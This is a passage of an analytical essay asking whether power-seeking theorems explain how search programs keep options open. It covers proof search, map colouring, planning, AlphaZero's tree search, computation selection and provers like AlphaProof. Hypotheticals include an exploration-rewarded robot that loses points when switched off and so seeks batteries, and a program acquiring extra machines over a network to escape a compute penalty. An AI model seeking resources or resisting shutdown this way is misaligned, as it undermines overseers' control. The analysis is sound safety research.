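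In this description the scarce resource is the computing budget. The program never returns to an earlier state, because the number of inspections left only goes down. This matches the remark in *Selection vs Control* that deciding what to evaluate next is a kind of control, even when what it controls is a search. The part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER also applies again. Suppose the program can inspect A with a quick method that uses one unit of its budget or a slow one that uses two, and that it can stop whenever it likes. After the quick method it can do a copy of everything it could do after the slow one, and it has one more unit left. For most reward distributions over these states, the quick method therefore leads to at least as much POWER.

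A larger budget helps wherever the proof lies, much as a charged battery helps a robot wherever it has to go. This is a form of instrumental convergence inside the search. But none of the program's actions can add inspections to its budget, so the only way to have more left later is to use fewer now.

### A policy that already has the answer

The POWER numbers and the success rates in the table rest on different assumptions about what the program is given. POWER uses the optimal policy for each reward function. If the proof is at C, the reward function is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, and the optimal policy goes straight to C. It needs one inspection and doesn't need to keep B in memory. If the proof is at A, a different optimal policy goes straight to A, so a program that always had the right policy would never need to search.

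The difference comes down to the order of two operations. For an option f and a reward function R, let f · R be the total reward that the option collects. POWER is based on

E[max (f · R)],

which means finding the best option for each reward function and then averaging the results. A program that can't see the rewards has to choose one option for every case, so the most it can expect is

max E[f · R],

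which means averaging the results for each option and then taking the best average. With one inspection and four equally likely locations, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 1/4. The same thing happens with independent random rewards on the right-hand branch. A program that can see the rewards gets 3/4 on average, while one that has to pick a leaf blindly gets 1/2, which is no better than going left.

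The difference can even reverse a ranking. In one environment, Turner and colleagues make two of the five endings almost impossible to discover. The agent chooses between a left-hand state with two endings that are easy to find and a right-hand state with one easy ending and the two hidden ones. POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. If we count only the policies an agent finds by trial and error, it is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right.

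In a real proof search, one branch might contain a single short proof, while another contains fifty proofs that each require twenty correct steps with ten choices at each step. The second branch then has fifty proofs among 10²⁰ possible lines. For a program that can make only a million inspections, the first branch is almost certainly better, although the second keeps more proofs within reach in principle.

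### Different goals and an unknown location

Another difference is that the theorems average over agents with different goals. Each agent acts on its own reward function, and only the person predicting its behavior is uncertain which function that is. A theorem prover usually has a single goal, which is to find any correct proof of the given statement. It keeps several branches because it cannot determine which of them contains a proof.

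Jung and colleagues illustrate this kind of option-keeping with a goalkeeper facing a penalty. If he has no idea where the shot will go, he stands in the middle of the goal so he can move either way. His aim, to stop the ball, is the same wherever it goes. If he knew the shot would go to his left, he would have no reason to stay in the middle.

The same test separates the two reasons for keeping options open. If the proof search has the location of the proof, it can delete the other three leaves at once. The warehouse robot might seek batteries even with a perfect map of the warehouse and complete certainty about its task, because it could still need more charge to get to the far end.

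This is easy to miss because the numbers can be the same. Going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward draws, and three inspections find the proof 3/4 of the time. The first 3/4 is the share of possible goals for which a fully informed agent would go right, while the second is the chance that an uninformed program with a fixed goal will succeed. We could write the four possible locations as four reward functions, so that both calculations average over the same list, but the program would still have to choose its inspections before learning which one was real. So the theorems do not explain why theorem provers keep branches, which programmers could explain more simply long before 2021.

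### Two older ways to keep options open

One technique is *least-constraining-value ordering*. It applies to problems in which a program must assign values to several variables without breaking any rules. *Variable and value ordering*, a section of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, uses the example of colouring a map of Australia in red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring regions match. Suppose Western Australia is already red and the Northern Territory is green. South Australia borders both, so it can only be blue. If the program now colours Queensland blue, South Australia will have no colour left, because it also borders Queensland. A program using this technique therefore tries red first for Queensland, because red rules out fewer choices for the neighbours.

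Colouring Queensland red leaves three ways to finish the map, and colouring it blue leaves none. But the three differ only in the colour of Tasmania, an island with no neighbours, and the program needs only one legal map. It avoids blue because blue can't lead to a solution, and it doesn't average over different goals to decide this. If it did choose blue, it would soon find that South Australia had no legal colour and go back, so the technique only saves time.

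Russell and Norvig point out that the ordering makes no difference if the program has to find every solution, or if there is no solution, because it then has to try every value anyway. Likewise, in the small tree, a program that has to establish that none of the four leaves contains a proof must inspect all four, whatever order it chooses.

They also recommend a seemingly opposite rule for deciding which region to colour next. The program should choose the region with the *fewest* legal colours left, because a failure is most likely to show up there soon. This can be a thousand times faster than a fixed or random order, though the results vary widely. The two rules are compatible because the program has to colour every region eventually but needs only one colour for each. So a good search sometimes goes where the options are fewest, to find out early that a line of search will fail. An agent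 that had to live with the result could not treat a dead end as useful information in the same way.

*Least-commitment planning*, which dates from the 1970s, leaves decisions out of a plan until something forces the planner to make them. A plan for a trip abroad can include buying a plane ticket and a guidebook without specifying which to buy first. The planner puts the two purchases in order only if they turn out to interfere with each other. A plan with five unordered errands covers 120 possible schedules, and the planner avoids working through them one by one.

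Veloso and Stone found that this was often not the most efficient strategy, although many researchers had come to believe that it was for most planning problems. If a planner fixes the order of some steps early, it can simulate them and use the resulting state to make better choices about the rest. A planner that leaves the order open doesn't have this information and may have to go back over bad choices of action. But fixing the order early can be very inefficient when the steps interfere in complicated ways. Their program, FLECS, can switch between the two strategies, even in the middle of a problem.

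A planner that commits early inside a search can learn from the commitment, and undoing it takes only time. Committing early can therefore be sensible, whereas it would be a mistake if keeping options open were valuable in itself. A traveller who buys a non-refundable plane ticket to see how the rest of the plan works out also learns something, but she can't get her money back.

### Taking the result outside

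For the numbers 1/2 and 3/4 to describe power in the world, where the program finishes would have to affect something outside the search. Suppose an engineer connects the tree to a workshop. If the program finishes at A, a lathe starts. If it finishes at B, C or D, a drill, a saw or a press starts, respectively. Once a machine is running, the program can't stop it or start another.

The program's choices now have different effects outside, which is the most basic condition. In the sealed case all the actions were equivalent, so no theorem about POWER could rank them. But having some effect isn't enough. If the engineer connects B, C and D to the same drill, the right branch's three leaves lead to only one outcome in the workshop. Its world-level POWER is then 1/2, the same as the left branch's, even though its search-level POWER is still 3/4.

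Something must also select the program's choices based on those effects. Suppose that each leaf starts a different machine, but the program still looks only for a correct proof. In three of the four possible locations, the proof is on the right, so the program will usually start the drill, the saw or the press. To check whether this reflects a preference for the side with more machines, the engineer can swap the wires for A and B. A program that looks only for a correct proof will return the same leaf and start a different machine, while a program that selects by outcomes will change its leaf.

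Turner and Tadepalli draw a similar distinction using the opening of Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player will die unless the first of five possible actions is "down". A procedure that chooses according to rewards attached to the actions themselves will usually pick one of the other four and die. A procedure that chooses by where the player ends up will usually pick "down", because staying alive leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of retargetability less worrying, though also less useful in practice. A proof search is retargetable in a third way, since a different theorem will lead it to a different leaf. This too can be true without any outcome in the workshop affecting its choice.

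The selection can happen outside the program. If the engineer tries many versions of it and keeps the ones that start the machines she wants, her choices depend on effects in the workshop even if no line of the code refers to a drill. The theorems would then have to be about her procedure for choosing programs.

Finally, the theorem applies only if outcomes in the world have the structure it assumes. If the lathe starts at once but the machines on the right take an hour to warm up, there may not be the exact copy that Proposition 6.9 requires, though Theorem 6.13 can still apply to an agent that maximises its average reward. Turner and colleagues think that suitable forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

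Retargetability needs less symmetry, but the program must still be able to have the rearranged settings and to find the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, explored too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in other rooms therefore couldn't affect what it learned, so changing them couldn't retarget it to those rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable because those methods find more of the available outcomes. Similarly, a search that never reaches D can't come to favour the press, however much someone rewards it for doing so.

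Reversibility matters in the workshop as it did in the tree. If the program can switch off any machine and start another in a single step, Proposition 5.5 applies to the machines too, and a patient program's choice of which one to start can change its POWER only slightly.

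## Game-playing programs: exploring lines of play and making moves

On each turn, a chess program chooses thousands of times which line of play to examine next, then chooses a move. Examining a line is like inspecting a leaf in the small proof search, but playing a move is more like starting a machine in the workshop, because the program can't take it back.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses short, explicit rules to choose which lines of play to explore and which moves to make. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess by playing against itself, with no chess knowledge except the rules. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so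 AlphaZero's strength depended heavily on choosing well which positions to examine.

### One simulation at a time

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a chess position and gives each legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that look promising. It also produces a *value estimate*, a guess at how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

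The search is a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches at each possible move, and it does so by running many short simulations. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe what happens in each one:

1. Selection: the program follows the move with the highest selection score, does the same from the next position, and continues until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
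2. Expansion: it adds the legal moves from that position to the tree, each with a visit count of zero.
3. Evaluation: the network supplies a value estimate for the position and a probability for each of the new moves.
4. Backing up: the program retraces the path. For each move along it, the program adds 1 to the visit count and adds the value estimate to a running total, switching the sign at every other move because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

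Dividing a move's running total by its visit count gives its average value, Q. The selection score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c sets how much the second term counts. In the original AlphaZero, c grows slowly as the search goes on, while *AlphaViT* (2024), which describes a later program of the same kind, keeps it constant.

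The second term is an *exploration bonus*, an addition to a move's score because the program has tried it little. Suppose that c is 1.5 and that the program has run 100 simulations from the current position, divided among three moves:

| Move | Average value Q | Probability P | Visits n | Exploration bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
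| C | 0.30 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The next simulation goes through C, although C has the lowest average value. If the new position gets a value estimate of 0.30, C's average stays at 0.30 but its bonus falls to 0.43. B's score is then barely higher than C's, so the search turns to B. If the estimate is 0.90 instead, C's average rises to 0.40 and its score to 0.83, and the search follows C again.

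If the program has to move after these 100 simulations, it plays A, because it chooses the move with the most visits. It doesn't come close to playing C, even though C has the highest selection score, because a high selection score only means that a move is worth examining again. To get the most visits, a move usually has to keep a good average as the program examines it repeatedly, and one lucky estimate isn't enough for that.

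### Two decision processes in one program

In the search-level description, a state is the whole tree with its visit counts and averages, and an action is one more simulation. Every simulation starts again from the current position, so the program can return to C at any time, even if it hasn't explored C for a long while. The only thing it can't recover is the computing budget it has used.

The game itself is a second decision process, in which the states are board positions and the actions are moves. When AlphaZero plays a person, this is a world-level description, though that world is only a board of 64 squares and the program can act on it only by sending moves. When AlphaZero plays itself, the board is just more data in the computer's memory. In both cases, playing A rules out every game that begins with B or C.

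The chess clock connects exploring lines of play with making moves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a tournament player who thinks that moving a pawn is probably best. She can examine the pawn move further, look at a bishop move instead, or save her time for later in the game. If she is short of time, she may avoid a complicated move because she won't be able to work out its consequences. Her thinking time is therefore a resource in the game as well as in her analysis, which is not true of a sealed search.

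*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) gives a simple example of how the two are related. Someone has to choose between a room with two boxes of money and a room with five, and may keep the contents of only one box. As with the branches of the small proof search, the five-box room is better only if she can look inside the boxes before picking one. Similarly, a chess position with many possible continuations is worth more to a player who will have time to examine them.

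### Keeping options open on the board

In chess, *mobility* is a measure of a player's options on the board. In Stockfish 8, released in 2016, a player's mobility score depends on the number of squares her pieces attack. Silver and colleagues list mobility among the handwritten features that Stockfish weighted and added up to score a position. Its programmers had built a preference for open options into the program. The current Stockfish uses a neural network instead, and its developers removed the last of the handwritten scoring in 2023.

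McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated whether AlphaZero had learned something like a mobility score without being given one. They took copies of the network from many stages of its training. Using 100,000 positions from an archive of human games, they fitted a formula for each copy that predicted its value estimates from six of Stockfish 8's scores, including material (the total worth of the pieces), king safety and mobility.

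None of the six scores helped to predict the untrained network's estimates. Material and space had a measurable weight after 2,000 of the million training steps. Mobility had no measurable weight until 8,000 steps, and it became substantially more important from about 32,000. McGrath and colleagues think it makes sense that the network learned roughly what the pieces are worth before it learned that mobile pieces are an advantage.

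This correlation does not establish that the network calculates mobility, because mobile pieces tend to come with other advantages that the network might be responding to instead. The study also looked only for concepts that people already had. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tackles the harder problem of finding concepts in the network that go beyond human chess knowledge. Still, we would expect AlphaZero to learn about mobility, since a player with more good moves available usually has a better chance of winning.

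This is option-keeping in a real decision process with irrevocable actions, but the power-seeking theorems are a poor explanation of it. Like a theorem prover, AlphaZero has a single goal. Its reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If each possible final position had a random reward instead, a particular checkmate would seldom be the best ending against a fixed opponent, so an optimal player would usually pass it up to keep other endings within reach. But AlphaZero gets the highest possible reward for delivering any checkmate, even though checkmate removes all its remaining options. Zahavy and colleagues note that its discount rate is 1, so it may also win slowly, but it gains nothing from the extra moves.

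A strong player gives up mobility and pieces when doing so wins. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that a network can do this too rarely. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that follows AlphaZero's design, and worked out which move its network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 chess puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Of these puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network's final choice was a quiet move.

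When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the right answer, although safety and mobility are different. The adjustment also made the network fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

The search can correct the mistake without any change to the network. In these puzzles the correct move starts with a low P, so it gets few visits at first. But in 97% of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. Once the search has examined the sacrifice, it can visit that move more often because of its average value, and with enough simulations Leela plays it. So a program's network can favor cautious moves while its search still examines reckless ones, because examining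 them puts no pieces at risk.

Mobility also differs from POWER in that it involves a rival. The score that McGrath and colleagues used compares the two sides' mobility, so a player can improve it by restricting her opponent as well as by freeing her own pieces. Gaining options on the board therefore often means taking them from someone else, but the opponent has agreed to play and can lose only the game.

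### A bonus for looking and a reward for going

AlphaZero uses the exploration bonus only to decide where the next simulation goes. When it backs up the result, it adds only the value estimate to the running totals, so it does not rate a position more highly just because the position is new.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried adding a bonus to the reward itself. They trained one network to play as a team of different chess players. Every player except the first received an extra reward for reaching positions in which the pieces stood in different places from those typical of its most similar teammate. During a simulation, the program added up these rewards along the line of play and included them in the value it backed up. Once a player was different enough from its teammates, the extra reward fell to zero, leaving only the reward for winning.

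This bonus changed the moves the players made. They castled on different sides, arranged their pawns differently and preferred different moves in common openings. By choosing a suitable player for each opening, the team gained 50 Elo rating points over ordinary AlphaZero, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against it. To get this variety, the players had to reach different positions in their games instead of just examining them.

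Now suppose that A, B and C are rooms in a warehouse and a robot earns a bonus for entering rooms it has rarely visited. To look at room C, the robot has to drive there. The drive uses charge, and the robot may have to open a door or block an aisle on the way. It also can't return instantly to its dock afterwards. AlphaZero, by contrast, looks at move C by changing numbers in memory, and starts its next simulation from the current position.

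More importantly, the robot now has a reason to seek whatever helps it get to more rooms. If it earns 1 point for each room it enters for the first time, and ten rooms remain, it loses up to 10 points when someone switches it off. A battery or key that would get it into three more rooms is worth up to 3 points. This is the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, and it comes from a bonus that was only meant to encourage exploration. If someone stops AlphaZero's search early, the program may choose a worse move, but it loses no bonus, because the bonus was never part of what it was maximising.

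A bonus in the reward is still fairly harmless if the program can act only in a sealed simulation, as Zahavy and colleagues' players do when they play each other. A physical robot could also use exploration bonuses to plan its route on a map without being rewarded for novelty. So if a system's description mentions "exploration", we still know little about whether the system seeks anything in the world. We have to know whether the bonus only sets the order of its simulations or counts as reward and, if it counts as reward, what the system has to do to get it.

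### Computations as actions

Exploration bonuses of this kind come from the multi-armed bandit, the slot-machine problem that Demski counts as control. A common selection rule called UCT, a relative of AlphaZero's, treats each move as one of the machines. A gambler wants to try bad machines as rarely as possible, but as Sezener and Dayan point out, a program earns and loses nothing during its simulations. Examining a bad move takes the same computing time as examining a good one, and may be more informative. UCT therefore spends too little time examining moves that currently look bad.

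Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) make the same criticism in *Selecting Computations* and add that slot-machine rules provide no way to decide when to stop. They build on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald from around 1990, which treats choosing computations as a separate decision problem. In a *metalevel decision process*, the states are the program's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to what is uncertain. The actions are computations, each of which changes those beliefs but uses resources. The program can also stop and do whatever now looks best.

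*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run slow simulations of the damage to each city, but she doesn't have time to run them all. The simulations matter only because they may change which cities she evacuates, since running them has no effect on the tornado or the cities.

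The *value of a computation* is how much it is expected to improve the final decision if the program continues in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the computing. Suppose a program has analysed move A thoroughly and found that it wins 60% of the time. It has no information about move B, whose chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the program stops now, it plays A and wins with probability 0.60.

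Alternatively, it can first play out one random game after B. If B wins that game, which happens half the time, the program's estimate of B's chance rises to 2/3 and it switches to B. If B loses, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it stays with A. Its chance of winning is now

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.60 ≈ 0.633,

so the simulation improves the decision by about 0.033. It is worth running if it costs less than that, in the same units.

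If A wins 70% of the time, a single simulation of B cannot change the choice, because even a win only raises the estimate for B to 0.67. But two wins in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise it to 0.75. Running one simulation, and a second only if B wins the first, raises the expected win rate by 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017. A program that always assumes its next computation will be its last would stop too soon here. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this shortsighted rule recommends another computation, the optimal rule also continues.

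Uncertainty alone does not make a question worth examining. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, describes a program that has to guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can look up one of them. Suppose the first is a coin toss, and a wrong guess on it loses only 1/100 as much as a wrong guess on the second. The second answer is "no" with 90% probability. Looking up the first answer gives one bit of information, and looking up the second gives only 0.47 bits, but the second look-up prevents twenty times as much expected loss. A program that maximised information would wrongly look up the first answer, much as a chess program would waste its time working out which of two almost equal moves was slightly better.

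UCT's exploration bonus is an easily calculated substitute for the value of a computation. Tuisov derives it through two approximations. The first replaces a simulation's effect on the final choice of move with its effect on which move looks best at each point along the line. The second replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of how good each move could be. The resulting bonus doesn't account for how much is at stake in the final choice or how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect it. The bonus is therefore not a sign that the program values novelty or information for its own sake.

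### Trying the rule in Go

Hay and colleagues tested their approach in the board game Go, using the program Pachi. Pachi's search normally used UCT at every position in the tree. The new version chose which immediate move to simulate using an upper limit on the value of further simulations, and still used UCT deeper in the tree. It also stopped searching early if this limit fell below a set threshold. Both versions could save unused simulations for later moves.

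The two versions played each other on a small 9×9 board, with 1,000 games at each setting and between 5,000 and 15,000 simulations allowed per move. With the best threshold, the new version was almost always ahead. Its best result was winning 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. That lead is far too large to be luck, but the experiment changed the selection rule and the stopping rule together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Stopping early to save simulations helped most at intermediate allowances. With very few simulations, it led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

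A simpler experiment is better evidence for the selection rule itself. Hay and colleagues set up random problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate, and allowed between 200 and 2,000 samples before a final choice. Every method had to use all its samples, so stopping early could not affect the results. At every allowance, over 10,000 trials, the slot-machine rule behind UCT made considerably worse choices than the new rule.

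Sezener and Dayan later extended the idea beyond the immediate move. They tested it on artificial trees with 128 endings and at most 128 simulations. Their method beat all the others when the values of different endings were related, which only their method could take into account. When the values were unrelated, it tied with the best of the others. They warn that the method can take a lot of computing, so it may be worthwhile only when each simulation does too. Choosing computations perfectly is generally harder than solving the original problem, which helps explain why game programs use a crude bonus that takes almost no time to calculate.

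### When to stop

The optimal rule is to stop computing when no available computation would improve the decision enough to justify the time and resources it uses. Tuisov proves that one more computation can't make the decision worse in expectation, because the program can always ignore the result. If computing uses no resources and there is no deadline, the program therefore never has a positive reason to stop, and it may never meet the rule's condition for stopping.

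This changes if each computation lowers the program's score by a fixed amount, however small. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations is then at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. In the example where A wins 60% of the time, learning B's exact chance of winning would raise the program's own chance from 0.60 to 0.68, so perfect information is worth 0.08. If each simulation lowers the score by 0.001, an optimal program will run at most 80 on average. If each lowers it by 0.01, the program will run at most 8 on average. The program could stop immediately and lose nothing, so it would never plan to lose more by computing than it could possibly gain.

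That limit applies to the average. In some problems, an optimal program can continue for a very long time if its results keep cancelling out, though the probability of this falls quickly as the run gets longer, and the program is certain to stop eventually. The example with A and B also has a fixed maximum of 21 simulations at a cost of 0.01 each, or 237 at a cost of 0.001 each.

Stopping the search puts the program in a state it can never leave, much like shutdown in the power-seeking theorems. If we assigned random rewards to all the stages of an unlimited search, a patient program would more often than not delay stopping, because it could still reach many other stages. Under the actual reward, which is the quality of the decision minus a penalty for computation, an optimal program always stops, and often soon.

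Penalizing computation does not remove a program's incentive to compute, however. If the stakes are a thousand times higher, or the penalty a thousand times lower, the limit on computing is a thousand times larger. The penalty also restrains only the computing it applies to. In a metalevel decision process, the program can choose computations or stop, and no action gets it another computer. If a real program could obtain more machines through a network connection without incurring the designers' penalty, the theorem would not limit how many it used. Tuisov explicitly excludes internal actions that change the outside world.

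The limit also depends on the program being allowed to give a fallible answer. A chess program can stop at any time and play the move that looks best. Tuisov considers a search that may stop only when it can guarantee that its answer is correct. Such a search can still minimize its computing, but a heavier penalty on computing no longer favors stopping sooner. To restore the limit, the designers have to set a computing budget or let the program give up for a finite penalty.

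## Theorem provers with a proof checker

A chess program that runs out of time can still play the best move it has found, but a theorem prover can't use an incomplete proof to establish the theorem. Abandoning the one line that works is therefore worse for a theorem prover. Computer scientists studied which lines a prover can safely abandon long before anyone used neural networks to find proofs.

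### Deleting formulas without losing the proof

A classical prover starts with a set of formulas and applies rules of inference to derive new ones until it reaches the one to be proved. Suppose it has P(0), "if P(x) then P(f(x))" and "if P(0) then Q", and it has to prove Q. The first and third formulas give Q in one step. But the second formula also yields P(f(0)), P(f(f(0))) and so on without end, and a prover that always works on its newest formula never gets to Q.

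In *Search Strategies for Theorem-Proving*, Kowalski complains that people confuse two kinds of completeness. Inference rules are complete if they are enough to prove everything that follows from the starting formulas. A search strategy is complete if it eventually generates everything that the rules can derive. The prover in the example has good enough rules but an incomplete strategy. Kowalski proves that a strategy is complete if it ranks the candidates so that only finitely many can come ahead of any given one. Generating formulas in order of how many rounds of inference they need usually meets this condition, but always working on the newest formula does not.

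A related property is *fairness*. Bonacina and Hsiang, in *On the modelling of search in theorem proving*, call a strategy fair if it finds a proof whenever the rules allow one. Any strategy that never postpones a needed inference indefinitely is fair.

The prover can still delete some formulas. If it also has the equation f(x) = x, it can replace P(f(f(0))) with the equivalent formula P(0). The rest of the infinite series reduces to P(0) in the same way. Bonacina and Hsiang call rules that delete formulas *contraction* rules. These rules delete only *redundant* formulas, which follow from the remaining ones and aren't needed for the proof. A redundant formula stays redundant for the rest of the search, so the prover never has to bring it back. Fairness then requires only that the prover eventually draw the consequences of the non-redundant formulas it keeps.

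Deleting a formula also shrinks the unexplored part of the search, because the prover can no longer reach anything that was reachable only through that formula. Bonacina and Hsiang prove that stronger contraction rules eventually shrink this unexplored part more. They also note that provers with contraction generally perform better.

The deletions still need care. If a prover has two copies of a formula and deletes each because the other makes it redundant, it ends up with neither. Kowalski reports that he had earlier tried to prove one kind of deletion safe, but that the proof failed because it ignored the search strategy.

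Contraction is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good search generally keeps its options open. Suppose a prover stores P(0), P(f(0)) and P(f(f(0))), and we give each formula an independent random reward, as in the POWER calculations. The highest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average. Contraction leaves only P(0), whose average reward is 1/2. By this measure the prover has lost power, although it can still prove everything it could before.

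Completeness also doesn't limit how long it will take to find a proof, and if there is no proof, the prover may never stop. With a limited budget, it has to estimate which branches are promising. The prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) chooses the next branch at random, giving every branch a nonzero probability and higher probabilities to those with higher value estimates. It therefore covers the whole tree in the long run, much like a fair classical prover, but this can take a very long time. If a branch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen at each step, there is still a 37% chance that the prover has not visited it after a thousand steps.

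### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning. DeepMind presented it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language for writing programs and formal proofs. The prover writes a *tactic*, a command such as "split this into cases", and Lean carries it out and returns the remaining goals. When no goals remain, a small core program called the *kernel* can check the whole proof. A program that accepts or rejects finished proofs is a *checker*.

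At the level of the search, the states are goals still to be proved and the actions are tactics. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt AlphaProof's search on a much smaller scale in *NanoProof*. They point out that, unlike in an ordinary decision process, a single tactic can lead to several next states, and the prover has to continue from all of them.

In one example, the prover has to show that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. One tactic splits this into four cases, depending on whether each number is zero. The search tree branches in two ways. The prover needs only one tactic that works for each goal, but it has to prove every goal that the tactic leaves.

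This makes the number of open branches a poor measure of how many options a prover has. Suppose the prover has four branches in memory, each with an independent 90% chance of success. If they are alternative tactics for the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 99.99%. If they are four cases that must all be proved, the chance of proving the goal is about 66%.

AlphaProof's value estimate also differs from AlphaZero's in that it predicts how much of the proof remains. In Kripner and Straka's version, a proof's score is minus the number of tactics along its longest branch. Suppose the network estimates that the four cases need 2, 3, 4 and 7 more tactics, and that a different opening tactic would leave a single goal needing 9. Counting the opening tactic, the longest branch has 1 + 7 = 8 tactics on the first route and 1 + 9 = 10 on the second, so the first has the better estimated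 score.

After choosing the first route, the search works on the case that appears to need 7 tactics. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof gives priority to the subgoal that looks hardest because the longest branch determines when the proof is finished. If that case turns out to need 12 tactics, the first route is 13 tactics long, and the search can switch to the second, which is still in memory. As in map colouring, finding out early that a route will fail is better than finding out late.

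An exploration bonus like AlphaZero's makes the search return to tactics it has tried little. But a chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a tactic is a piece of text, so the number of possible tactics is practically unlimited and AlphaProof can only sample some of them. AlphaZero plays a move and then searches again from the new position, but AlphaProof runs a single search per theorem and never commits to a step along the way. If it sampled only once at an important goal and missed the right tactic, it would have no later chance to find it. It therefore samples more tactics at goals it has visited often. With Kripner and Straka's settings, ten times as many visits lead to roughly four times as many rounds of sampling.

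Some tactics leave goals that depend on each other. To prove that 2 ≤ 5, a prover might look for a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. If it works on the first goal alone and picks 7, it has made the second impossible. Provers of this kind keep the two goals together in one state and store the earlier state, so they can return to it and pick 3, having lost only some computing time.

These programs discard branches too. Kripner and Straka's prover rejects any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the same path, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in one run. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that treats two lines as one when they reach equivalent goals. The prover can also use some of its budget to try to disprove a goal, and if it succeeds, it can abandon every line that depends on that goal.

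### Training during the search

DeepMind's AlphaProof also learns while working on a problem, through a method called *test-time training*. It generates variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and trains its network on the proofs it finds. A variant might restrict a claim about all whole numbers to the even ones. According to a Korean newspaper article, Dong-Ilbo's *스스로 문제 풀고 지식 쌓는 AI*, the variants number in the millions, in addition to about 80 million statements in AlphaProof's main training.

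People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

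For AlphaProof, Kripner and Straka list 100,000 TPU-days (days of running one Google AI chip) for translating training problems into Lean, 80,000 for the main training, and 500 per problem for test-time training. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues later used AlphaProof with less computing, at about $60 for 27.5 TPU-hours. At that price, 500 TPU-days of test-time training would cost about $26,000 per problem.

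In the small proof search with four leaves, the program could not add inspections to its budget. Test-time training doesn't add any either, but it makes each later inspection more likely to succeed. This is the closest thing in AlphaProof's search to gaining a resource. Under Turner and colleagues' alternative measure, which counts only the policies that an agent has found, POWER would increase as AlphaProof learned. But DeepMind's training procedure controls when variants are generated and how many chips are used. AlphaProof has no tactic that starts its own training or requests another chip.

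### What the provers of 2026 can reach

General language models now do much of the work that AlphaProof did with a specialised network. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent with formal solutions to all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for university students. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. Some provers have also settled research questions. In January 2026, Harmonic's Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no known solution.

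Tsoukalas and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, built AlphaProof Nexus around the language model Gemini. Gemini writes a *sketch*, a Lean file in which "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof. Lean returns error messages and Gemini revises the file. The full version also keeps whole proof strategies open by storing sketches in a shared database, where other models rank them by how plausible, clear and novel they are. It then uses a rule with an exploration bonus to choose which sketches to develop.

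This version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, for a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem, excluding much of the cost of the failures. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine. A basic version that alternated between Gemini and Lean solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest. A database of alternative strategies therefore seems to save money on hard problems, but Gemini could find these proofs without one.

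The provers differ more in what they can do outside the proof. *OpenProver* (2026) gives its worker models three Lean tools, while the agent in *OEIS Open* (2026) has an ordinary command line.

| Prover | What it can use | Limit on its computing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean tactics | set by the people running it |
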